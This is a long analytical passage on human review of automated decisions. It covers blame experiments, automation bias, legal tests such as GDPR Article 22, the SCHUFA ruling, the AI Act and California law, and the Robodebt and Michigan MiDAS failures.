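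The researchers asked five employees about an imagined busy morning on which an operator obeyed a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. The shift supervisor in the scenario had filled the tank half an hour earlier but was out of the room. One interviewee, a control-room operator, thought the imagined operator had acted mostly correctly and had little responsibility for the loss. The other four, a shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker, considered the operator fully or almost fully responsible.

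Some of them said the operator should have consulted the supervisor. The researchers' calculation leaves out this option, but consulting the supervisor would rarely have been worthwhile. Lost production costs 50 shekels a minute, so calling the supervisor about every alert would save money only if each call took less than two seconds. If the operator already suspected a false alert, the limit would be about 14 seconds.

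Five people are too few to show how managers in general assign blame, and operators have an interest in excusing each other. The researchers compare the result to the fundamental attribution error, in which observers explain someone's behaviour by their character and pay too little attention to their situation.

### When the driver and the car both fail

Larger studies have asked the public about car crashes. Awad et al. (2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, each either a human or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into a pedestrian. People mainly blamed the backup, whether it was a human or a machine. In other stories, the main driver failed to avoid a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene. When one driver was human and the other a machine, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point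 scale in each of the first two studies.

A human's presence also reduced the blame on the industry, meaning the car or its manufacturer. When a fully automated car failed to avoid the pedestrian, the industry's average blame rating was 76. When a human backup also failed to act, the rating was 60, although the car had made the same mistake. A benefits official who lets a wrongful stop pass under veto review is in a similar position to the backup driver, which suggests that the software's provider, and perhaps the agency, might get less blame because she was there.

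The effect may be small, however. When the researchers showed newspaper-style stories to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans, people blamed the human only 2.6 points more than the machine. The difference was statistically reliable, but it would have little effect on who gets blamed in a real case.

Other experiments suggest that people are not generally lenient towards machines. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 people read about crashes involving only one driver and blamed machines more than humans for the same mistakes. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 people, using cases from driving, medicine and the military. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that was a human or a machine. When they blamed one more, they blamed the other less. This fits the finding that a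 human backup reduces the blame on the car, but not the finding that the human gets more of the blame.

People may blame supervisors simply for having that role. *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* compared supervised AI systems and robots with fully autonomous ones. People considered the supervisor more responsible and more deserving of punishment when the system was supervised, and considered all the other parties who might be liable more responsible when it was autonomous. If people reacted the same way to the benefits agency, ending the official's review would shift blame towards the provider and the agency's management, as critics of weak review would want.

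People may still blame a supervisor even when automation has made her job harder. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, her car and its manufacturer were, and whether she could have taken control in time. According to the abstract published by PAVE, a campaign on automated vehicles, they mainly blamed the driver, although they recognised that she had been less able to avoid the crash.

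### Jurors and a missed brain bleed

The backup driver and the dairy operator both went along with a machine that was wrong. A reviewer who overrules a machine that is right may get even more blame. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Michael Bernstein describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing a brain bleed or a lung cancer. AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page from a company that sells AI for radiology, gives the shares who found the radiologist liable:

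| What the AI did | Missed brain bleed | Missed lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| Found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

If the AI found the brain bleed but participants also learned that half of its alarms were false, the share fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

Participants had some reason to treat the cases differently. An alarm gives a radiologist a reason to look again, especially if alarms are rarely false. But if jurors often think this way, a radiologist can protect herself by agreeing with the AI, even when she has good grounds to disagree. The benefits official has the same incentive. If she refuses to stop a claimant's benefits and the claimant turns out to earn too much, the software's recommendation will be evidence against her. If she wrongly agrees to stop the benefits, she can point out that the software made the same mistake. This would be only a partial defence,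 since half the participants found the radiologist liable for the brain bleed even when the AI had missed it too.

A later experiment by the same team tested whether it matters when the radiologist looks at the scan. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes 282 people who read about another missed brain bleed. Doctors gave the patient a drug that made the bleeding worse, causing permanent injury, according to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026). In one version, the radiologist examined the scan only after the AI had flagged it as abnormal. In the other, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. She missed the bleed in both versions, but participants sided with the patient less often when she had read the scan twice.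 Bernstein told AJMC that reading scans twice takes longer but probably reduces the radiologist's legal risk.

The extra reading did not help this patient, but participants may have seen it as a sign of care, which is reasonable to consider when judging negligence. However, the veterinary radiologists in the study by Fogliato and colleagues did not seem to be more accurate overall when they made their own judgment before seeing the AI's. Similarly, if the benefits agency introduced a form requiring its official to record her own decision first, the form could do more to protect her from blame than to protect claimants from mistakes.

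A real jury would hear witnesses from both sides and discuss the evidence, so these percentages don't predict verdicts. Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI. Bernstein says in Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) that people's perception of AI, and its effect on human liability, is evolving quickly.

### Not looking and not believing

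The official's fault depends partly on whether she knew about evidence that contradicted the system. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without looking at available evidence that contradicts it. In the strong form, she knows about that evidence and follows the system anyway.

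They regard weak automation bias as a kind of negligence. The person meant no harm, but someone in her role should have checked. Strong automation bias is a kind of deference, in which she treats the system's judgment as better than her own because it comes from the system. They think this interferes with her autonomy and her duty to exercise judgment when the stakes are high. They accept some deference, since it can be rational to trust a system that reliably does much better than people at a task people can't check.

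Neither form applies if the reviewer had no practical access to the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues count evidence as accessible only if someone with the right expertise could recognise the contradiction without unreasonable burden. They also exclude deference caused by institutional pressure. Their example is a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of risk tools but preferred to use them because doing so reduced their professional risk.

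Applied to the cleaner's file, the distinction gives these results:

| What the official did | Type of bias | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Had time to open his payslip but didn't | Weak | With her, for not checking |
| Read the payslip, saw that he earned half the recorded amount, and trusted the software | Strong | With her, for giving up her own judgment |
| Had forty seconds and no practical way to see the payslip | None | Mainly with whoever designed the job |
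| Saw the error, but her manager had forbidden overrides | None | Mainly with the manager, though she could have reported the error |

Strong automation bias is harder to establish than weak automation bias. In an experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts made 560 estimates with an AI's help. They abandoned their own earlier assessment for the AI's in 67 cases, which improved 29 estimates and made 38 worse. The experts may have been unsure of themselves and reasonably trusted a system that had served them well before. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is still excessive if the system's performance doesn't justify it, however unsure the person is. In their example, a loan officer thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. He knows the AI learned from data with too few such applicants, but accepts its "high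 risk" label because the system is usually right.

The loan officer is a more convincing example than the pathologists because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case. The 38 bad changes show that the experts' trust was often misplaced, but an expert could not tell at the time whether her own change would be one of the 29 good ones. An investigator should therefore ask what the benefits official knew about the software's weaknesses and whether she had opened the payslip. If a colleague had told her the week before about the double wage reports, she would have much less excuse for trusting the software over the payslip.

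### Whether the blame is fair

These experiments record what people feel and whom they blame, but they cannot show who deserves blame. If most mock jurors hold a radiologist liable, they may be applying a sound standard of care or letting the AI's alarm influence them too much. Porter and colleagues hold that someone who causes harm deserves blame only if he also failed to meet a duty or a standard of care. The dairy operator pressed the button that ruined the milk, and four of the five employees held him responsible. But if obeying the alert was the best policy, it is hard to say which duty he neglected.

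Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with manufacturers when a human driver has also made a mistake, and they suggest that national safety rules may be needed. Their experiments can't show that the higher blame rating for a fully automated car is correct, since people may blame a machine too much when it drives alone. The case for holding the manufacturer accountable therefore has to rest on what it knew and could have done.

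Blaming one person more is also no reason to blame another less, even if people tend to judge that way. If an official is careless, the director is still just as much at fault for buying software that nobody had tested on duplicate wage reports.

Better information might make outsiders' judgments fairer. Mock jurors were less severe when they knew the AI's error rate, and Douer and Meyer suggest showing managers how well the system and the person each perform. In the cleaner's case, the agency could record more than the official's signature, including how long she had to decide, what was on her screen, how often the software's recommendations were wrong, and whether anyone had warned her about double wage reports.

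## Whom the law treats as the decision-maker

A record of how long the official had and what was on her screen could also affect the cleaner's legal rights. She signed the order that stopped his payments, but the software had most of the influence over it. Some legal tests depend on whether an official decided at all, and the record adds little to those. For tests that depend on how much she could have changed, or on how closely the agency followed the software, the record may be the best evidence available.

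### One word in Article 22

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most organisations that handle personal data in the EU. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Losing a benefit clearly qualifies. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU treated the article as a general prohibition, so an organisation can breach it even if nobody affected invokes it.

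The prohibition does not apply if an organisation needs to automate the decision for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. In all three cases, the person must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own side and contest the decision. A parliament could therefore let the benefits agency remove its official from the decision, as long as someone hears the claimants who object. That would replace approval review with after-the-fact review, which helps only the people who ask for it.

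Regulators can treat a decision as "solely" automated under Article 22 even if a human touched the file. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has consistently stressed that human involvement must be meaningful and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). On this reading, the agency could not avoid Article 22 just by having someone click a button.

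An official with forty seconds per file has the authority, and probably the competence, but lacks time and information. An article in the National Law Review adds information to the list of what a reviewer needs, and warns that routine approval of a system's recommendations is unlikely to be enough. Wagner wrote in 2019 that the rules on automated decisions do not apply while a person rubber-stamps the output. Regulators read the rules as applying in that case, but somebody first has to find out how the person reviews the output.

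Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed amendments to the GDPR, including one that the campaign group EDRi, in *The Digital Omnibus*, describes as weakening the article. EDRi reported that member states had removed this amendment from an early compromise draft. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and talks will start once the European Parliament has agreed its own (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*). The existing text applies until the two sides agree on a change.

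### A score that counted as the decision

*OQ v Land Hessen* is better known as the SCHUFA case, after a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said its clients made the actual decisions.

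The data protection commissioner in the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so the woman went to a court in Wiesbaden. That court found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score was too low, and it asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score could itself be a decision under Article 22. The Court of Justice held that it could, where a lender "draws strongly" on the score.

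The judges were worried about a gap in the woman's protection. If the law treated only the bank as having made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain how it reached the score. The bank might have to explain the score but generally would not know how SCHUFA had reached it, so nobody who owed her an explanation could give one. The judgment gives her a right to ask SCHUFA, which has the information.

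As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the outcome depended on a factual finding about what lenders did with low scores. The Court of Justice did not examine how long bank staff spent on each application or whether they felt free to disagree. Its test also concerns only low scores, so a bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score could fall under the ruling even if its staff carefully study every applicant with a high one.

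The finding concerns agreement between the scores and the banks' decisions, and the Dane County trial showed that agreement does not prove influence. Banks might refuse most of the same people without the scores, because the same unpaid debts would deter them. But finding out what the banks would have decided without the scores would take years, and a woman who was refused a loan needs an explanation whether or not the score influenced the bank.

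It is unclear how far the ruling helps the cleaner. The court described a risk that arises when three parties are involved, but the benefits agency runs its software itself, so he can ask the agency for an explanation. The ruling would fit better if the provider calculated a score on its own computers, kept the method secret and sent the agency only a number.

The Court of Justice of the EU left the Wiesbaden court to assess whether German law contains a valid exception, so the ruling did not make credit scoring unlawful everywhere.

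### The fine on Uber

On 21 August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, says the case covers 2018 to 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

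The authority objected to two practices. Uber's software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected possible fraud, such as taking a needless detour or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. It also deactivated drivers with low customer ratings, at first temporarily and then permanently if the ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator that received the complaint, describes a "complete absence of human intervention", so the driver lost his income from Uber before anyone had looked at the evidence.

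Uber disputes the facts and the amount of the fine. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation, according to the Reuters report *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. It also said only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and everyone suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority had not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. Uber says the investigation concerned policies it abandoned years ago, and the authority agrees that the violations have stopped.

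Uber has appealed, and there was no final court decision as of 8 October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of that date. Rijo (2026) calculates in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* that the fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 4%.

The case gives little guidance on how good a human review has to be, because the authority found that there was none. If Uber shows on appeal that its staff did look at permanent deactivations, the court may have to decide whether they did so properly. *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a law firm commentary on Mondaq, reports the authority's view that human review must be effective and capable of changing the outcome.

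Article 22 also applies regardless of how accurate the software is. The authority did not have to prove that any suspended driver was honest, and software that correctly identified every fraudster would still have broken the prohibition unless an exception applied. This fits the view that people are owed a human who will answer for the decision. It should be harder to accept for someone who would keep human review only where it improves decisions, since Uber might have been punished for removing reviewers who made decisions worse.

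None of the fine goes to the drivers. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation, according to Sterling.

### Two uses of review in the AI Act

For systems like the agency's, the EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses that normally qualify, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. Human review can help keep a system out of this class, and the Act also requires it for systems in the class.

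Article 6(3) provides the way out. A system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". It must also do one of four limited things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
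- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling includes using personal data to evaluate a person's economic situation, which is roughly what the benefits software does. The provider therefore probably can't use Article 6(3), however carefully the official reads the output. The software might still fall outside the Act, because a program that only applies rules written by people may not count as an AI system.

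The exemption matters more for tools that do less. Suppose another provider sells the agency a tool that only summarises claimants' letters. Before the tool goes on sale, the provider judges for itself whether it is exempt and documents its reasons. It will probably call the tool preparatory. But an official who reads a summary first may anchor on it, so a tool intended as preparation can end up determining the outcome of many cases, and the provider has a commercial reason to believe that it won't.

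Article 14 applies to systems that remain in the high-risk class. The provider must design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice when something is wrong, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop them. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Having them check separately may matter a lot. Skitka found that adding a second crew member did not reduce errors, but the students in that study worked side by side.

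The deployer has its own duty under Article 26 to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 also requires some deployers to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and to describe how human oversight will work. Article 27 doesn't go as far as Green's proposal, since no elected body has to approve the assessment.

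These duties fall on organisations rather than the reviewer, and they apply regardless of who made the decision. The provider could satisfy Article 14 with a clear interface and a working override button, and the agency could still breach Article 26 by giving the official 400 files a day. As DLA Piper notes, the deployer controls how much time reviewers have and how their managers measure productivity.

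The agency has no such duties yet, because an amending law postponed the rules for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. That law has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert.

### Britain allows more automation

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, a decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. The Act states explicitly the requirement of meaningful involvement that EU regulators had to infer from the word "solely".

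According to the law firm Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the Act also lets British organisations automate significant decisions on the basis of their legitimate interests, which is not possible in the EU. They must tell people about these decisions and provide a way to contest them, including review by a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data. Mills & Reeve warns that Uber's process would not necessarily have been legal in Britain either.

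A British company that admits to having no reviewer can often carry on, provided that it offers the safeguards. It therefore has less reason to employ a token reviewer than a company in the EU, where a reviewer's signature may seem to make an otherwise unlawful decision lawful. The British company still has some reason to exaggerate its reviewer's role, because offering explanations and reviews to thousands of people costs money.

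The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data regulator, consulted until 29 May 2026 on draft guidance about automated decisions. The law firm Dechert, in *UK Data Regulator Calls For Review Of Automated Recruitment* (2026), says the draft expects businesses to assess thoroughly how much humans are involved. It also advises caution about letting software make the final decision on a job candidate instead of only analysing the data. The regulator had talked to employers and found that human involvement needed to be more consistent.

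Neither version of Article 22 specifies who is accountable in place of the human reviewer. The Automated Vehicles Act does so for self-driving cars by creating the role of an authorised company with its own duties.

### Three conditions in California

The California Privacy Protection Agency has written one of the more precise definitions of human involvement. Under its regulations on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, a reviewer must meet three conditions. She must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, review and analyse the output along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

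If a reviewer fails to meet any of the three conditions, the business is using technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. For significant decisions, the business must then generally notify people in advance and let them opt out or appeal to a human. Many weak reviews would fail the second condition, because it covers what the reviewer does with the evidence as well as the powers she holds. An official who saw only the software's summary of the cleaner's file would not meet it.

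California also has a new law for employers, SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *California's "No Robo Bosses Act" Is Now Law* (2026), it covers discipline and dismissal, with these rules:

| How far the employer relies on the system | What the law requires |
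|---|---|
| Solely | The employer may not do this |
| Primarily | A human must corroborate the output with the underlying data or other relevant information, and the employee must get written notice |
| Less than primarily | No corroboration or notice |

If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it to support the decision. Suppose a program recommends dismissing a cleaner for missing three shifts. A manager who only checks that the output lists three missed shifts hasn't corroborated it. She would need to check the rota or ask the cleaner's supervisor, who might remember that two of the shifts were on a public holiday.

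The statute does not define "primarily", and Crowell & Moring expects its meaning to be the main point of dispute in early cases. Once it is clear that the employer used such a system in the decision, the statute requires the employer to prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps the employee, who has no way to find out how long the manager spent on the file. An employer could defend itself with records of what its managers read, or with a test in which it hid the recommendation from some managers.

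One weakness of SB 947 is that a manager looking for evidence to corroborate a recommendation already knows what the software recommended, so she may find the missed shifts and never ask about the holiday. The law does not require her to form her own view before she sees the recommendation, but the experiments on the order of these steps suggest that doing so might not change her final decision much. The law's requirement that she go back to the original evidence seems more promising.

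The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, though an employee can also seek punitive damages and legal costs. The law protects employees but not independent contractors, so it does not cover a driver who works for a platform as a contractor.

Colorado's 2024 AI Act used a broader test. It covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision, meaning that the system assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The benefits software would have met that definition even with an official's careful review, because the software could still have changed the result. The legislature later postponed the Act to June 2026 while it debated how to rework it, so the 2024 wording may not apply today.

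### A letter that decided nothing

An Australian case raises the question of whether there is a decision if no human made one. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Mr Pintarich owed a large tax debt, plus interest. An officer at the tax office entered some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter saying that the office would accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Mr Pintarich paid it. The tax office later told him that nobody had decided to waive the interest and that he still owed it.

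Two of the three judges in the Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter looked like such an expression, but the officer had not considered whether to cancel the interest. The letter was therefore not a decision, even though it had gone out in a deputy commissioner's name.

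The third judge, Duncan Kerr, dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with the way governments work, since computers increasingly make decisions that once required human thought. A person who receives an official letter can't know what any official was thinking. If an agency can disown a letter by showing that no official thought about it, the agency benefits when its officials think less.

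The majority's reason was that only particular officials have the power to cancel interest, and a faulty template should not be able to give away public money that none of them agreed to give away. On that reasoning, though, a benefits agency that let its software send out stop notices might not have validly stopped anyone's payments. Some claimants might get their money back because nobody had lawfully taken it, but others might have no decision to challenge under a statute that allows courts to review "decisions".

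A legislature can prevent the problem. Australian social security law allows the department to use computer programs to make decisions and treats the results as decisions of its secretary. The cleaner would have a decision-maker to name in his appeal, even if the secretary had never heard of him. Such a provision establishes only who made the decision, which can still be unlawful for other reasons, as debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme were.

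*Pintarich* was about validity, meaning whether an act has legal force, which is a separate question from liability. In the Air Canada chatbot case, which had similar facts, the Canadian tribunal did not need to find that anybody at the airline had decided to offer the cheaper fare. It held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the company had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay compensation. An organisation can therefore be liable for statements its software generates even where they have no force as decisions.

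### Suing the company that made the software

SCHUFA argued that its clients made the decisions. Workday has argued the same in the discrimination suit over its software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, who brought the suit, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software and was rejected for all of them.

According to Montgomery, a federal judge in San Francisco ruled on 22 June 2026 that the case could go ahead. Workday must answer claims that its tools broke California civil rights law and the Americans with Disabilities Act, partly by using signs of disability such as gaps in work history. Mobley still has to prove that the software discriminated.

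The same judge had already addressed the argument that only the employer decides. In 2024, she allowed claims against Workday to proceed on the theory that it was the employers' agent. American discrimination law can cover an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday part of a traditional hiring task, namely rejecting some applicants and recommending others. If so, it would not matter that the employer made the final choice among the remaining applicants, because anyone the software rejected would never reach the manager making that choice.

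This approach bases liability on the function a company performs and doesn't require a single decision-maker, so the employer and the vendor can both be liable for the same rejection. That seems fairer than letting each avoid liability by proving that the other decided. It also means a vendor can't protect itself just by writing in its contract that a human always makes the final decision.

This theory would not cover every vendor. A company that sells a spreadsheet does not become the employer's agent when a manager uses it to sort applicants by age, because the manager did the sorting. Hiring software falls between the spreadsheet and the recruiter, so a court would have to look at how much choice the employer left to it. The theory also belongs to discrimination law, and the cleaner lost his money because his wages were reported twice. To use a similar argument against the software's provider,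 he would also have to show, for example, that the error mostly affected people of one ethnic group.

### The cleaner's file under each test

Suppose the official spent forty seconds on the cleaner's file, saw only the software's summary, and signed, though she had the formal power to refuse. She agreed with the software on 194 of the 200 files in the batch. Several of these laws would not cover a benefits agency, but their tests can still be applied to her decision.

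| Test | What it depends on | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Whether her involvement was meaningful | A solely automated decision, if somebody can show how she worked |
| SCHUFA ruling | How strongly the agency drew on the output | The recommendation was the decision, if the ruling covers software an agency runs itself |
| AI Act, Article 6(3) | Whether the system materially influences decisions or profiles people | High-risk |
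| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Whether people could oversee the system properly | The provider may comply, but the agency probably does not |
| UK Act of 2025 | Whether her involvement was meaningful | Solely automated, but possibly lawful with safeguards |
| California privacy regulations | Whether she analysed the output and other relevant information | The software substantially replaced her |
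| SB 947 | Whether she corroborated the output | The agency could not rely on the recommendation |
| *Pintarich* | Whether an official reached a conclusion | She made a decision |
| *Mobley* | Which part of the task the provider's software performed | Her signature would not by itself protect the provider |

Most of the tests depend on who or what influenced the decision, or at least on more than who signed it. Under *Pintarich*, which is the exception, her signature probably gives the stop legal force, because forty seconds is enough to reach a conclusion, even a bad one. The result would be less certain if she had pressed a button marked "approve all", since she would have reached no conclusion about the cleaner in particular.

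The agency could therefore tell a court that she had decided and hear from a regulator that she hadn't. The two findings are compatible because the court is considering whether the stop took effect, while the regulator is considering whether the agency was allowed to produce it that way. But a lawyer could mislead a judge by quoting one finding to answer the other question.

Tests that look beyond who signed the decision can also give different results once the review improves. Suppose the agency gives the official seven minutes per file and the original wage records, and improves the software enough that she still agrees with it in 194 of 200 cases. Her involvement is now meaningful under Article 22 and the British Act, and she meets all three Californian conditions. Yet the agency still stops payments in almost all the cases where the software recommends it, which is the kind of fact the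 court relied on in SCHUFA. A court that looked only at the rate of agreement would treat her the same as the official who had forty seconds per file.

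## What happened when organisations removed or thinned review

The benefits agency is invented, but real agencies in Australia and Michigan removed officials from very similar decisions. Both used software to compare what people had told the welfare office with what their employers had reported. Other organisations kept their reviewers but gave them targets, more work or a smaller share of the cases.

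### Robodebt

For years, Australia's Department of Human Services compared benefit records with tax records. A mismatch only opened an inquiry, in which a compliance officer checked the file and looked for more information before the department claimed any money back. Each year, officers handled the roughly 20,000 files with the strongest signs of overpayment.

The Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, removed the officer from most cases. The software sent people requests to explain a mismatch. If they didn't, it averaged their income, spreading a year's earnings evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 from July to December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She therefore appears to have earned A$13,000 while claiming benefits, although she earned nothing in those months.

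By Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*. Officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. The scheme covered payments as far back as 2010–11, so people might need six-year-old payslips to prove they owed nothing.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the department's use of income averaging was inaccurate and broke the rules for calculating income. An officer who applied the same average would have produced the same false debt. The earlier officers had been useful because they looked for evidence that the tax records lacked, a task Robodebt left to the person accused of owing money.

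Staff who saw a problem could do little about it. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the commission described the automation as a set of rules that could not go beyond defined actions. A welfare rights service told a parliamentary inquiry that employees could not override the automated process, and gave the example of a disabled client whose debt recovery should have paused during her appeal, according to her record.

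Appeals did not correct the method either. In 2017, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled in several cases that averaging could not by itself prove a debt. The department did not appeal his rulings but kept raising debts against other people in the same way. It stopped relying solely on averaging in November 2019, three years after the scheme first drew heavy public criticism, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA.

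In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government repaid what it had collected and added compensation, so taxpayers bore the cost. In a sealed chapter, the commission referred some individuals to other bodies for possible action.

### Fraud by default in Michigan

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used to leave findings of fraud to its staff. According to *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2020), the consultancy CSG advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the result seemed too harsh on the claimant. But CSG also recommended that the agency's new software, MiDAS, only propose decisions for an examiner to review. An examiner who disagreed would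 need a manager's approval.

The agency went further and let MiDAS decide many cases alone between October 2013 and August 2015. The process worked like this:

1. MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and the employer's records, and sent the claimant a questionnaire.
2. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, it found that she had intentionally committed fraud. It did the same if she chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if she denied any intent.
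3. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
4. If she did not appeal within 30 days and did not pay, the agency took her tax refunds and then part of her wages.

The software could not judge whether anyone had meant to mislead the agency. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped collecting benefits in 2013. The next year, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She says she never saw it, though she admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she no longer wanted benefits. In 2015, the agency demanded $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380 because she had not replied.

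Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that when the state later reviewed its fraud findings, 93% of the first automated cases it checked were wrong. That figure is based on 22,427 cases, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. The final results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

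| Stage of the review | Who made the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Software alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| By May 2017 | Software with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The 93% figure is therefore accurate for the first batch but too high for the automated cases as a whole. The groups in the last two rows also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that staff halved the error rate.

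Cases did not go to staff at random. The cases that staff handled also involved contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who had moved house or missed an email were less likely to answer a questionnaire, so they were probably more common among the automated cases.

"Staff involvement" could also mean very little. Staff who decided a case applied the same rules as the software, including the rule that treated a claimant's failure to respond as fraud. In the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, an agency witness said an examiner had made the findings, but the system's record labelled those steps "batch", its term for an automatic change, and showed them seconds apart.

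A reversed fraud finding does not prove that the claimant owed nothing. The state said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. In others, it had no proof either way. Of the staff cases reversed by May 2017, 72% had relied on wages averaged over a whole quarter, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many employers were slow to do.

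Robodebt also used averaging, and in Michigan the method produced thousands of unsupported findings in cases that staff had handled. Even if staff prevented some errors, a 44% error rate is very high for accusations of fraud.

### Who paid for MiDAS

Appeals resolved only 4,955 of the fraud cases from this period, about 7%. The state reviewed the rest and reversed roughly 44,000 findings against people who had not appealed. Many of them had learned of the accusation only after the appeal deadline.

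The right to appeal still helped protect the officials. In 2023, a federal appeals court ended the case against two of the agency's supervisors (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). The four claimants left in the suit had all received notices and could have appealed months or years before the state took any money, and the court found no clearly established law that made this procedure inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices were constitutional.

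The software company and CSG argued that the agency alone had set the rules. In 2020, the district court refused to drop them from the case on that ground because both had worked closely with the agency on MiDAS. The claims against them were still pending when the supervisors won.

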